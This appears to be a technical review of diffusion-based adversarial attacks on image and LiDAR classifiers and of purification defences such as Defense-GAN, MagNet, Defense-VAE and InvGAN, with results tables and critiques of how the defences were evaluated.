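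The clearest measurements of this trade-off come from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, attacked networks that label every point in a driving scene as, for example, road, car or pavement. They used range images, which are grids of 64 by 1,024 pixels that each hold a distance. A diffusion model generated each scene from a map of labels, and the attack steered it to raise the labelling network's average error. For comparison, they generated every scene again from the same noise without the attack.

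Accuracy is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, and realism is measured by FRID, a version of FID for range images. The attack used the gradients of one network, CENet, and the scenes were also tested on a second, RangeNet++, to see whether they transferred. SegPGD in the table is a norm-bounded attack on scenes the model had already generated.

| Attack | Loss of overlap, CENet | Loss of overlap, RangeNet++ | FRID |
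|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106.9 |
| Guidance, s = 3 | 25.7% | 18.7% | 98.6 |
| Guidance, s = 6 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Guidance, s = 10 | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| SegPGD, ε = 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

As s increases to 6, the damage grows and realism barely falls. At s = 10, realism drops sharply. Starting the push three quarters of the way through denoising instead of halfway lowered FRID from 136.1 to 117.2, but also reduced the loss on CENet from 64.2% to 50.5%.

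Guidance is less impressive as an attack. SegPGD did more damage than guidance did at any strength, and it kept the scenes about as realistic as guidance at s = 6 did. Both networks also performed poorly on the generated scenes before any attack. CENet's overlap started at only 9.2 out of 100, so a loss of 46.8% brought it down to 4.9. Guidance did avoid the speckle that norm-bounded attacks leave at larger budgets, and Bouras and colleagues present it as a complement to those attacks.

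Attacks on models that combine images and text also use guidance. *When World Models Dream Wrong* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvDiffVLM, which combines gradients from several models to make images that mislead vision-language models not used to make them.

### Steering towards two classes at once

In their survey, Alotaibi and Ahmed count eighteen papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers. They distinguish attacks that guide the sampling, such as AdvDiff and the later ScoreAdv, from attacks that alter an image's latent representation.

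Collins and colleagues found a basic problem with plain guidance. Pictures generated from the same noise with and without the classifier's gradient looked almost the same, so the unrestricted attack had in effect made a small perturbation. Their explanation is that the diffusion model keeps the picture close to natural images while the gradient pulls it to the nearest point with the wrong label. For an ordinary classifier, such points lie imperceptibly close to almost any natural image.

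Their attack, NatADiff, tries to make the wrong class visible in the picture. For a burger that the classifier should call a banana, the diffusion model gets one prompt that says "burger" and another that says "banana and burger". The noise estimate mixes the two:

n̂ = n̂(xₜ) + (1 − m) · w · v_burger + m · r · v_both

Each v is the difference its prompt makes to the noise estimate, and w and r set the strength of the two prompts. The experiments started with a mixing weight m of 0.2 so people would still see a burger. If the picture did not fool the classifier, the attack raised both m and the gradient strength and tried again.

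NatADiff also averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image before computing the gradient. Rotating or cropping an image often makes faint perturbations ineffective, so the averaging makes the gradient favour them less. To protect image quality, the attack repeatedly adds some noise back and denoises again, which lets the diffusion model correct errors. Generating each image took about 103 seconds.

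Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images per run with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, and tested them on nine ImageNet classifiers. The table gives results for attacks that used ResNet-50's gradients. The transfer column gives the average success rate on the other eight classifiers.

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success on eight others |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% |
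| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 49.6% |
| Plain guidance, similar class | 99.9% | 38.9% |
| NatADiff, random class | 96.9% | 51.8% |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3% | 64.3% |

Adversarial training gave little protection. The similar-class images fooled an adversarially trained Inception network 66.8% of the time, compared with 68.3% for an ordinary one.

These rates look better than they are, partly because the attack in the similar-class setting picks the target whose name is closest in meaning to the true class. This favours confusions that Hu and colleagues consider too easy, such as mistaking one kind of shark for another.

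Collins and colleagues' main results also lack a baseline error rate for Stable Diffusion images made without an attack, though the classifiers got 5.7% of ordinary photographs wrong. With random target classes, plain guidance transferred at 31% to 34% using gradients from any of three very different networks. These similar rates suggest that many of the errors came from the generated pictures rather than the attack. NatADiff's lead over plain guidance is more reliable than its absolute success rate because both methods used the same diffusion model.

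Collins and colleagues also wanted their images to resemble natural errors, so they measured FID against ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers get wrong. A lower score means a closer match. With random targets on ResNet-50, NatADiff scored 77.3 and plain guidance 92.4. With similar classes, the setting that transferred best, NatADiff scored 95.9 and plain guidance 92.7, so the images that fooled the most classifiers were not the ones most like natural errors.

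### Starting from a real photograph

A second design begins with an existing image and changes it. Most of these attacks use a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, which compresses the image before adding noise and decodes it again at the end. The attack usually goes as follows:

1. Compress the photograph and run the denoising process backwards for a number of steps, to find a noisy version that leads back to the photograph. This is called inversion, and it requires a form of denoising that adds no fresh noise.
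2. Add a perturbation δ to the noisy version.
3. Denoise and decode the result, and run a classifier on it.
4. Compute how the classifier's loss depends on δ, adjust δ and repeat from step 2.

The content-based attack ACA, the later SCA, and DiffAttack all follow this general plan, but they differ in how much they allow the image to change. DiffAttack also tries to preserve the image's layout. ACA can change a scene enough to add objects, such as a second aircraft.

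Step 4 needs a lot of memory because the computer has to store every intermediate image to compute the gradient through the denoising steps. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) removes this need by running two linked copies of the image. At each step, the copies update each other by formulas that the computer can reverse exactly, so it can recalculate the intermediate images instead of storing them. In one test, this cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes without reducing the success rate.

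IDATA also limits δ to the low-frequency part of the compressed image, which holds broad shapes and shading. For each copy, it minimises

log f(y | x_adv) + λ · LPIPS(x, x_adv)

where y is the true label and x the original photograph. The first part lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label, and the second penalises visible change. The experiments used λ = 2 and 20 rounds of updates, and added δ after 20 of the 50 noise levels.

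Pan and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs using one network's gradients and tested the results on ten others. With gradients from ResNet-50, IDATA succeeded 62.7% of the time, compared with 60.9% for DiffAttack and 60.5% for ACA. Before any attack, the error rate averaged 10.6% across the eleven networks. IDATA's lead over ACA is small, but its images are much closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.133 compared with 0.378 for ACA.

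The low-frequency limit improves appearance but not transfer. When Pan and colleagues added it to the memory-saving version, LPIPS fell from 0.159 to 0.138 and the success rate fell from 67.3% to 65.0%. They say the limit improves transferability. It may do so for a fixed amount of visible change, but this test doesn't show that.

Using gradients from a network called Mixer-B, IDATA succeeded against four adversarially trained networks 62.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for ACA and 21.0% for the pixel attack PI-FGSM.

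### Attributes and preferences

A third design changes what the attack optimises. SemDiff adjusts semantic attributes through the diffusion network's internal features, much as earlier GAN attacks changed a face's age or eyeglasses. Adversary preferences alignment (APA) treats looking like the original photograph and fooling the classifier as conflicting preferences. It first aligns the diffusion model with the photograph's appearance, then attacks using gradients gathered over many denoising steps.

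In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested two variants of APA on 1,000 photographs and eleven classifiers. For each classifier, they averaged the results of attacks that used the gradients of other networks. The classifiers correctly identified 89.4% of the unaltered photographs. APA-SG cut this to 28.0% and APA-GC to 17.7%, compared with 39.4% for DiffAttack and 38.6% for ACA.

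The preferences still conflicted. APA-GC was the strongest of these transfer attacks and also had the worst FID of the unrestricted ones, at 72.0. Its images kept their layout but had visible flaws, such as a distorted brick wall and scribbles on a racetrack.

### Querying the classifier instead

Chen and colleagues' own attack, from November 2026, sends images to the target and uses the probabilities it returns, without needing the target's gradients or a substitute network. The attack inverts a photograph over the last five of 20 denoising steps, then searches for a better version of the noisy image before denoising begins and after each step.

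The search estimates the gradient by trial and error. Let S(x) be the logarithm of the target's confidence in the wrong label that it currently rates highest. One of the six methods that Chen and colleagues adapted, ZOsignSGD, adds random noise uₖ to the compressed image x and records how S changes:

ĝ = (1/q) · Σₖ (S(x + ηuₖ) − S(x)) / η · uₖ

Here η is the size of the noise and q is the number of tries. Directions that raise S get a positive weight and directions that lower it get a negative one, so their weighted average points roughly in the direction that increases S. The attack then moves every number in x by a fixed amount according to the sign of ĝ. With 60 or 120 queries per search, six searches use up to 360 or 720 queries per photograph.

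The attack can also steer the denoising towards the runner-up class, using what the diffusion model has learned about that class's appearance. The table compares these versions with the transfer attacks. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, and lower FID and LPIPS mean better images.

| Attack | Accuracy, eleven ordinary networks | Accuracy, four adversarially trained networks | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
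| None | 89.4% | 83.2% | 57.8 | – |
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 43.9% | 65.4 | 0.143 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 35.4% | 64.8 | 0.386 |
| APA-SG | 28.0% | 26.0% | 65.2 | 0.250 |
| APA-GC | 17.7% | 16.5% | 72.0 | 0.220 |
| Queries, 360 | 21.3% | 15.5% | 59.4 | 0.108 |
| Queries, 720 | 12.1% | 9.6% | 59.6 | 0.107 |
| Queries, 720, with steering | 6.1% | 5.5% | 67.4 | 0.164 |

With 720 queries, the attack lowers accuracy more than any transfer attack and produces better images. Steering towards the runner-up class makes the attack stronger but raises FID by almost eight points, the same trade-off as with the classifier's gradient. Chen and colleagues also tried a gentler form of steering that searches for a small change to the original prompt. At 60 queries per search, it lowered accuracy on the ordinary networks from 21.3% to 15.4% and raised FID by less than one point, but it nearly doubled the total number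 of queries.

Most of the attack's effect comes from the query search. Steering alone left ResNet-50 with 85.2% accuracy, while the search alone cut it to 20.8%. But in the same paper's toy example, which uses two-dimensional points instead of images, the search alone succeeded in only 10% of runs, because each denoising step pulled the point back towards its original class. Adding steering raised this to 100%. Evidently the pull is much easier to overcome on real images.

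The adversarially trained networks in these results are easier targets than a network trained on PGD examples, because all four are older Inception-family networks hardened mainly against single-step attacks. The attack has an advantage over transfer attacks against these networks because it measures the hardened network's own responses instead of a substitute's.

### Transfer between architectures

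Norm-bounded attacks transfer best between similar networks. In Pan and colleagues' tests, PI-FGSM images made with ResNet-50 fooled the other convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small overlapping patches, 63.6% of the time on average. They fooled transformers, which relate all parts of the picture to each other, only 31.6% of the time. IDATA narrows this gap by changing the picture's broad structure. It fooled the convolutional networks 73.2% of the time and the transformers 55.0% of the time.

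How often the images fool other networks also depends on which network supplies the gradients. IDATA images made with Swin-B, a transformer, fooled other networks 65.0% of the time, compared with 37.6% for images made with Inception-v3. Pan and colleagues report 43.0% for Inception-v3, but their average includes attacks on Inception-v3 itself.

The original AdvDiff transfers poorly to other classifiers. Images made with ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same design, only 20.5% of the time. Dai and colleagues raised this rate to 52.0% by lowering the classifier's confidence in the true label instead of raising its confidence in a chosen wrong one. The change also raised FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, from 16.2 to 22.8.

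### Which scores can be compared

In Chen and colleagues' table, the transfer attacks never query their target before the final attempt, whereas the query attack may submit 720 images and see exact probabilities for each. The table shows how much that access helps, but it doesn't show that the query attack would outperform the transfer attacks without it.

The comparison with a label-only attack has a similar problem. Latent-HSJA, which uses the predicted label but no probabilities, left ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries, compared with 20.8% for the query attack. After 7,200 queries, Latent-HSJA fooled the network less often, and accuracy rose to 45.2%. It uses the extra queries to move the image closer to the original, until the image is right on the boundary between two labels. Saving the image as an ordinary file then rounds the pixel values, which can be enough to restore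 the correct label.

Image content also affects LPIPS. Chen and colleagues also ran NatADiff, which left the ordinary networks with 34.3% accuracy. Its LPIPS was 0.738, but that figure compares a newly generated burger with a photograph of a different burger, so it doesn't measure the damage done by the attack. FID allows for new pictures, but it favours attacks that make small changes to real photographs. It also depends on the sample. Chen and colleagues' untouched photographs scored 57.8, while Dai and colleagues' generated images scored 12.3, which can't mean that the generated images looked more real than photographs.

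The same attack on the same type of network can give very different results. Collins and colleagues report that Inception-v3 misclassified 47.1% of DiffAttack images made with ResNet-50, while Pan and colleagues report 69.0%. Part of the difference existed before the attack, since the first group's copy of Inception-v3 misclassified 7.6% of the unaltered photographs and the second group's misclassified 19.5%.

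## How does Defense-GAN clean an image before it is classified?

Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest image that a GAN can produce, and the classifier labels the replacement. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) introduced the method in *Defense-GAN*. They expected a GAN trained on ordinary images to produce a close match for any ordinary image, but not to reproduce most of what an attacker adds.

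Defense-GAN searches the GAN's latent space, adjusting the code until the generated picture matches the input. Song and colleagues' attack also searches the latent space, but it adjusts the code until the classifier makes a mistake. Defense-GAN's search does not use the classifier.

### The search

The defender first trains a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty on the classifier's own training images, without using their labels. Each image x that arrives later goes through these steps:

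1. Draw R random codes.
2. From each code, take L steps of gradient descent on the squared distance ‖G(z) − x‖²: z ← z − η · ∇_z ‖G(z) − x‖², where η is the step size.
3. Keep the code z* whose image is closest to x.
4. Classify G(z*).

In the paper's appendix, the update in step 2 has a plus sign, which would move the picture away from x. Most of the experiments used L = 200 and R = 10, which comes to 2,000 gradient steps per image.

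The defender can keep the existing classifier or train a new one on reconstructions of the training images. Samangouei and colleagues tested both and expected little difference if the GAN is good enough. Neither version needs adversarial examples for training, so the defence isn't specific to one attack.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the generator produces G(z) = (z, z). Its range is then the line on which both pixels are equal. The clean image is (1, 1), and the attacker adds (0.3, −0.1) to get (1.3, 0.9), ignoring the usual upper limit of 1. The search minimises

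(z − 1.3)² + (z − 0.9)²

The slope of this expression is 4z − 4.4, which is zero at z = 1.1. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves to 0.44, 0.70, 0.86 and 0.96, and comes within 0.01 of 1.1 after ten steps. The classifier therefore receives (1.1, 1.1).

The attacker's perturbation is the sum of (0.2, −0.2), which is at right angles to the line, and (0.1, 0.1), which is along it. The projection removes the first part and keeps the second, so the perturbation's ℓ2 size shrinks from 0.32 to 0.14. If the attacker adds (0.2, 0.2) instead, the projection removes nothing, because (1.2, 1.2) is already on the line.

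Most changes to a real image move it out of the generator's range. If the range were flat with 100 dimensions, a random change to 784 pixels would on average have only 100/784, or 13%, of its squared length along the range, so projecting the image onto the range would keep about 36% of the change's length. But an attacker who knows the generator can choose a change that lies along the range. The images from Song's latent search are an extreme case, because Defense-GAN would pass them on almost unchanged if its generator could also produce them.

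### What the theory covers

The defence must also leave untouched images roughly as they were. To argue that it does, Samangouei and colleagues cite a theorem from their own earlier work on reconstructing images from a few measurements, *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa, 2018). If G_t is the generator after t training steps, the theorem states that

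E[ min over z of ‖G_t(z) − x‖₂ ] → 0 as t → ∞

In words, the average distance from a real image to the nearest image in the generator's range shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes that

- both networks have enough capacity to represent the data;
- the discriminator reaches its optimum at every training step;
- every update of the generator improves its score in the GAN game;
- the real images follow a continuous distribution over a bounded region.

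Kabkab and colleagues say these conditions may be too strict in practice, since it may be infeasible to train the discriminator to its optimum at every step. The first and last conditions also conflict. The set of images that a smooth generator can produce from a 100-number code has no volume in a 784-dimensional pixel space, so its images can't match a distribution that is spread continuously over that space. If real images lie on a thin manifold instead, the theorem's conclusion may still hold, but its proof doesn't apply.

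The theorem also doesn't cover attacked images. Suppose the clean image x lies in the generator's range and the attacker adds δ. The generated image closest to the attacked one is then at most ‖δ‖ from it, and so at most 2‖δ‖ from x. This bound allows the cleaned image to be further from the original than the attacked image was. Samangouei and colleagues present the removal of adversarial noise as a hypothesis and test it by experiment.

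### The results reported in 2018

The experiments used FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack. CW searches for a small perturbation δ to the image x that still fools the classifier, with no fixed limit on the perturbation's size. It does this by minimising ‖δ‖ + c · h(x + δ), where h is low when the classifier is wrong and c sets the weight given to h.

The table gives the range of accuracies across four classifiers for the white-box attacks, and across eight pairs of a target classifier and the attacker's substitute network for the black-box attacks. FGSM had a perturbation budget of ε = 0.3. MagNet is an earlier defence that cleans images with a different kind of network.

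| Test | Undefended | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white-box FGSM | 2–33% | 96–99% | 8–19% | 6–79% |
| MNIST, white-box CW | 3–14% | 92–99% | 2–4% | 1–28% |
| MNIST, black-box FGSM | 21–81% | 88–94% | 46–76% | 11–98% |
| Fashion-MNIST, white-box FGSM | 8–14% | 63–90% | 9–17% | 14–80% |
| Fashion-MNIST, black-box FGSM | 21–51% | 37–59% | 30–55% | 26–78% |
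| CelebA, white-box FGSM | 5–10% | 91–93% | 9–11% | 11–78% |
| CelebA, white-box CW | 4–7% | 75–82% | 10% | 7–57% |

On MNIST, Defense-GAN seemed to restore nearly all of the lost accuracy, and it was far more consistent than adversarial training. However, the adversarial training used FGSM examples, which makes it weaker than the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. On CelebA, 75% accuracy under CW is a modest result, because the task has only two labels, male and female, and guessing would be right about half the time.

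Defense-GAN did worst against black-box FGSM attacks on Fashion-MNIST, where adversarial training beat it in six of the eight pairings. Samangouei and colleagues blame the size of the perturbation, ε, which they say makes the clothes hard even for people to classify. The accuracy of one classifier protected by Defense-GAN fell from 88.4% at ε = 0.1 to 51.3% at ε = 0.3. The researchers show sample images but did not test people on them, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from clothes that nobody could recognise.

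One Fashion-MNIST classifier scored 87.9% under white-box FGSM but only 58.6% and 47.9% under the two black-box versions, all with the same budget. A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge and run the black-box attack, so accuracy under the best white-box attack should never be higher than under a black-box attack. The white-box attack used here was evidently far from the best available.

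Samangouei and colleagues argued that the search itself makes white-box attacks difficult, because the attacker has to compute gradients back through all L steps. They cited one classifier's accuracy under white-box FGSM, which was 94.7% with 25 steps and 98.8% with 200. But a longer search also reconstructs clean digits better. Another classifier's accuracy on clean digits rose from 92.7% to 98.6% with the same increase in steps, so better reconstruction alone may explain the improvement under attack.

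*Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019), which shares two authors with Defense-GAN, also casts doubt on the 2018 figures. Lin and colleagues computed FGSM on the classifier alone and then passed the images through Defense-GAN. With ε = 0.3, accuracy was 83% on MNIST and 34% on Fashion-MNIST, well below the ranges in the table. They do not explain the gap. Attacks designed with the generator in mind reduced accuracy far more, and one in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal and colleagues, 2017, later revised) cut it to 3%.

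### How many steps, how many starts

The next table shows the effect of the number of steps L for one classifier trained on reconstructions, with ten starts per image and black-box FGSM at ε = 0.3.

| L | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% | 80.4% | 40.4% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 48.1% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 51.2% |
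| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% | 94.9% | 51.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% | 95.9% | 55.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% | 96.4% | 53.4% |

More search steps keep improving accuracy on clean images. Under attack, MNIST accuracy peaks at around 400 steps and then falls, because a longer search starts to reproduce the adversarial noise as well as the digit. Stopping early is therefore part of the defence, although the formula defines the cleaned image as the closest one in the generator's range. On Fashion-MNIST, the peak comes at 800 steps.

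The best setting therefore depends on the data, and presumably on the attack, which the defender doesn't know in advance. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that this makes L and R hard to tune.

The number of starts matters even more. In the two-pixel example any start leads to z = 1.1, but a real generator's range is curved. Gradient descent can get stuck at a poor match, such as a different digit. With L = 100 on MNIST, the results were:

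| R | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% |

With a single start, the defence turns almost 30% of clean digits into images the classifier mislabels. If starts succeeded or failed independently, and one success were enough, five starts would raise clean accuracy to 1 − 0.296⁵, or 99.8%. The actual accuracy was 95.2%, so either some digits are hard to reach from most starts, or the closest match sometimes shows the wrong digit.

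On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy also depended on whether the classifier had trained on original images or reconstructions. With one start, a classifier trained on reconstructions labelled 84.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 56.0% for one trained on the originals. Even with 1,600 steps and ten starts, a gap of five percentage points remained. The two classifiers were expected to perform alike, and they came closer to doing so on MNIST.

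### Running time

With 200 steps and ten starts, cleaning one 28-by-28 image took about 0.68 seconds on a 2015-era graphics processor. At that rate, cleaning the 10,000 MNIST test images would take almost two hours. The time grows in proportion to the number of steps, L, because each step depends on the one before. The starts can run in parallel, and increasing them from one to twenty raised the time per image only from 0.54 to 0.83 seconds.

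Extra parallel starts add little time only if the processor has spare capacity. In *Defense-VAE*, Li and Ji (2018) timed Defense-GAN on 1,000 images and found that going from 10 to 20 starts nearly doubled the total time, from 442 to 876 seconds. Samangouei and colleagues considered the running time acceptable for most applications, but it would be a serious obstacle for a system that must classify video in real time.

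### Detecting an attack

The search also measures how far the input was from anything the generator can produce. Defense-GAN can use this distance to flag an attack whenever

‖G(z*) − x‖² > θ

where θ is a threshold. A low threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. In the two-pixel example, the attacked image (1.3, 0.9) is at a squared distance of 0.08 from its reconstruction (1.1, 1.1), while the clean image is at zero. But (1.2, 1.2) is also at zero. The test detects exactly the part of a change that the projection would remove, and misses the part that survives.

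In the 2018 experiments, detection worked well against black-box FGSM when L and R were large. When they are too small, the search can leave a large distance even for clean images, which makes them look adversarial. Small perturbations were hard to detect without also flagging many clean images.

Lin and colleagues later measured how well Defense-GAN detects attacked images, using AUC, the probability that a random attacked image scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Against FGSM attacks with ε = 0.3, the AUC was 0.99 on MNIST and 0.96 on Fashion-MNIST. It was 0.65 on CIFAR-10, where ε was about a tenth as large and the images are much harder for a GAN to reproduce.

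### MagNet, the closest forerunner

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) had already combined cleaning with detection. It uses an autoencoder trained to copy clean images, in the hope that it copies ordinary content well and adversarial noise badly. The autoencoder cleans an image in one pass, without a search like Defense-GAN's.

MagNet first rejects an image if the autoencoder's copy differs too much from the original. On MNIST, each detector's threshold was set to reject at most 0.1% of clean validation images. On CIFAR-10, MagNet also compares the classifier's confidences for the image and its copy, since these can differ sharply even when the two look alike. An image that passes these tests goes through the autoencoder, and the classifier labels the copy.

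In MagNet's main tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not MagNet's parameters. On MNIST, MagNet correctly classified or rejected over 99% of the adversarial images in nine of ten attack settings and 92% in the other. On CIFAR-10, these figures ranged from 76% to 100%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. The MNIST FGSM tests were easy because ε was only 0.005 or 0.01. At 0.01, the undefended classifier still got 91.1% of the images right.

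Meng and Chen reported that an attacker who knows how their defence, MagNet, works can defeat it. When they ran the CW attack through the autoencoder as well as the classifier, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero. They proposed training eight autoencoders and choosing one at random for each image. This brought accuracy back to about 81%, but mostly because the attacker had targeted only one of the eight. If accuracy is zero when the targeted autoencoder is chosen and about 93% otherwise, the expected accuracy is 7/8 × 93%, or about 81%. Meng and Chen did not test an attack that tries to fool all eight at once. A few months later, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reported bypassing MagNet more than 99% of the time by attacking a separately trained copy of the defence.

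MagNet's very low scores in the Defense-GAN paper come from tests with much larger perturbations than the FGSM ones it was first tested on. The paper describes only the cleaning network of its MagNet baseline, although MagNet relies on its detectors to reject large changes, so the comparison probably understates what the full system could do against those images. Samangouei and colleagues argued that Defense-GAN is more robust, especially against white-box attacks, because it searches for a code instead of computing one in a single pass through an encoder.

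### Replacing the search with an encoder

Defense-VAE went back to cleaning an image in a single pass. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder turns an image into a range of likely codes and whose decoder turns a code back into an image. Its loss has one term for the difference between the output and the desired image and another that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. Li and Ji trained theirs to reconstruct the clean original from an attacked image, whereas an ordinary VAE learns to copy its input, including any noise. They made twelve attacked versions of every training image, using FGSM, FGSM with a random first step, and CW.

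Defense-VAE cleaned 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images in 9 seconds, about 49 times faster than Defense-GAN with its usual settings. The table gives average accuracy under attack. For the last column, Li and Ji also trained the VAE and the classifier together.

| Test | Defense-GAN | Defense-VAE | Defense-VAE, trained with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white-box | 97.4% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, white-box | 82.6% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
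| MNIST, black-box | 91.7% | 97.6% | 98.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, black-box | 49.1% | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10, white-box | 41.0% | 44.3% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-10, black-box | 16.3% | 34.9% | 41.5% |

Without the joint training, Defense-VAE was slightly worse than Defense-GAN in the white-box tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Its large lead in the black-box tests is less surprising because those tests used FGSM, and the VAE had trained on thousands of FGSM images with similar perturbation sizes. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Li and Ji copied Defense-GAN's scores from the 2018 paper, so the two defences protected different trained classifiers.

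Unlike Defense-GAN, a defence trained this way depends on knowing the attack. When Li and Ji left CW out of the training, accuracy under CW on Fashion-MNIST fell from 74–87% to 31–44%. Adding DeepFool, an attack that makes similar perturbations, to the training restored most of the lost accuracy.

Lin and colleagues kept that advantage in InvGAN, which uses an encoder to start the search instead of replacing it. The encoder I learns to invert a finished generator, much like the inverter that Zhao and colleagues built for their attack, but without any real images. Training draws a random code z, generates G(z) and adjusts the encoder in three ways:

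- I(G(z)) should be close to z;
- the picture rebuilt from that code should be close to G(z), up to a tolerance that avoids rewarding blur;
- a discriminator should be unable to tell the rebuilt pictures from the generator's usual ones.

For an image x, gradient descent then starts from I(x), so it needs no random restarts. The main tests used 1,000 steps, half of Defense-GAN's usual total. Lin and colleagues aimed the FGSM and CW attacks below at the classifier alone. The FGSM budget was 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 8 on the 0–255 scale on the other two datasets.

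| Dataset | Clean, undefended | Clean, Defense-GAN → InvGAN | FGSM, Defense-GAN → InvGAN | CW, Defense-GAN → InvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 98% → 99% | 83% → 78% | 96% → 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 81% → 88% | 34% → 28% | 80% → 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 44% → 66% | 43% → 60% | 44% → 58% |
| CelebA | 97% | 89% → 93% | 88% → 90% | 88% → 92% |

InvGAN damages clean images less and does better against small perturbations. It does worse against the two large FGSM attacks, perhaps because the encoder was not trained on heavily altered images and starts the search in the wrong place.

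Those large perturbations are also the easiest to detect. InvGAN compares the classifier's internal features for an image and its reconstruction, instead of their pixels, and its AUC for detecting FGSM was above 0.99 on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Meng and Chen had likewise found that MagNet's detector catches large changes and its autoencoder corrects small ones. For changes of intermediate size, where neither works at its best, MagNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell but stayed above 80%.

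On CIFAR-10, the search often found an image that was close to the original in pixels but showed something else. In a separate test with a simpler GAN, plain gradient descent from a random code reached a mean squared pixel error of 0.03, compared with 0.10 for the encoder alone. Yet a standard classifier recognised 59% of the encoder's reconstructions and only 44% of those from the search. Even with the encoder's help, the defended classifier got 66% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, 29 percentage points fewer than with no defence.

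## How was Defense-GAN broken?

In 2018, an attack fooled Defense-GAN on 45% of MNIST digits, and in 2019 another cut its accuracy to between 3% and 5%. Both attacks avoided computing gradients through the search that Defense-GAN runs on every image. Its inventors had expected that search to block attacks.

### The search as an obstacle

To compute a gradient through Defense-GAN, a white-box attacker has to work out how the code that the search ends on would change if a pixel of the incoming image x changed. Each step of the search starts from the code that the previous step produced. Differentiating the search's update rule with respect to x gives

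Jₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) · Jₜ − ηMₜ

Here η is the step size, Jₜ describes how the code at step t changes with each pixel, Hₜ holds the second derivatives of the squared distance with respect to the code, and Mₜ holds the mixed derivatives with respect to code and pixels. Attackers call this calculation unrolling the search. With L steps, it multiplies up to L matrices, and Samangouei and colleagues concluded that it becomes impractical when L is large.

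Unrolling works well in the two-pixel example. With a step size of 0.1, H is 4 and M is −2 for each pixel, so each step turns J into 0.6J + 0.2. Starting from 0, J goes to 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392 and settles at 0.5, which is correct because the best code is the average of the two pixels. Unrolling can fail with a real generator because the squared distance may curve downward in some directions. In those directions H is negative, so the factor multiplying J at each step exceeds 1. A factor of 1.05, repeated over 200 steps, multiplies an early contribution by about 17,000, so that it dominates the rest of the gradient.

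Samangouei and colleagues even gave their white-box attacker the random starting codes, but this hardly changed the classifier's accuracy. They took the attacks' poor results as evidence of robustness, but the results could equally mean that the gradients were useless.

### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave this problem its name. A defence has obfuscated gradients if its design prevents attackers from getting useful gradients, so that gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples are still there. They found three kinds:

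- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, such as Defense-GAN's search.

They also listed five results that should make a researcher suspicious:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
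- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Two of these signs were already visible in the Defense-GAN paper. The table compares white-box and black-box FGSM on MNIST, both with ε = 0.3. The ranges cover two substitute networks for each target.

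| Classifier | Undefended, white-box | Undefended, black-box | Defense-GAN, white-box | Defense-GAN, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.7% | 54.3–63.4% | 98.8% | 91.4–93.1% |
| B | 2.2% | 21.3–28.2% | 95.6% | 88.4–90.6% |
| C | 33.1% | 66.5–80.5% | 98.9% | 92.2–93.6% |
| D | 3.8% | 39.3–46.4% | 98.0% | 91.6–92.7% |

Without a defence, the white-box attack does far more damage than the black-box attack, as expected. With Defense-GAN, the black-box attack does more damage for all four classifiers. Classifier A, for example, misclassifies 1.2% of images when the attacker knows everything and 7% to 9% when the attacker doesn't know the parameters.

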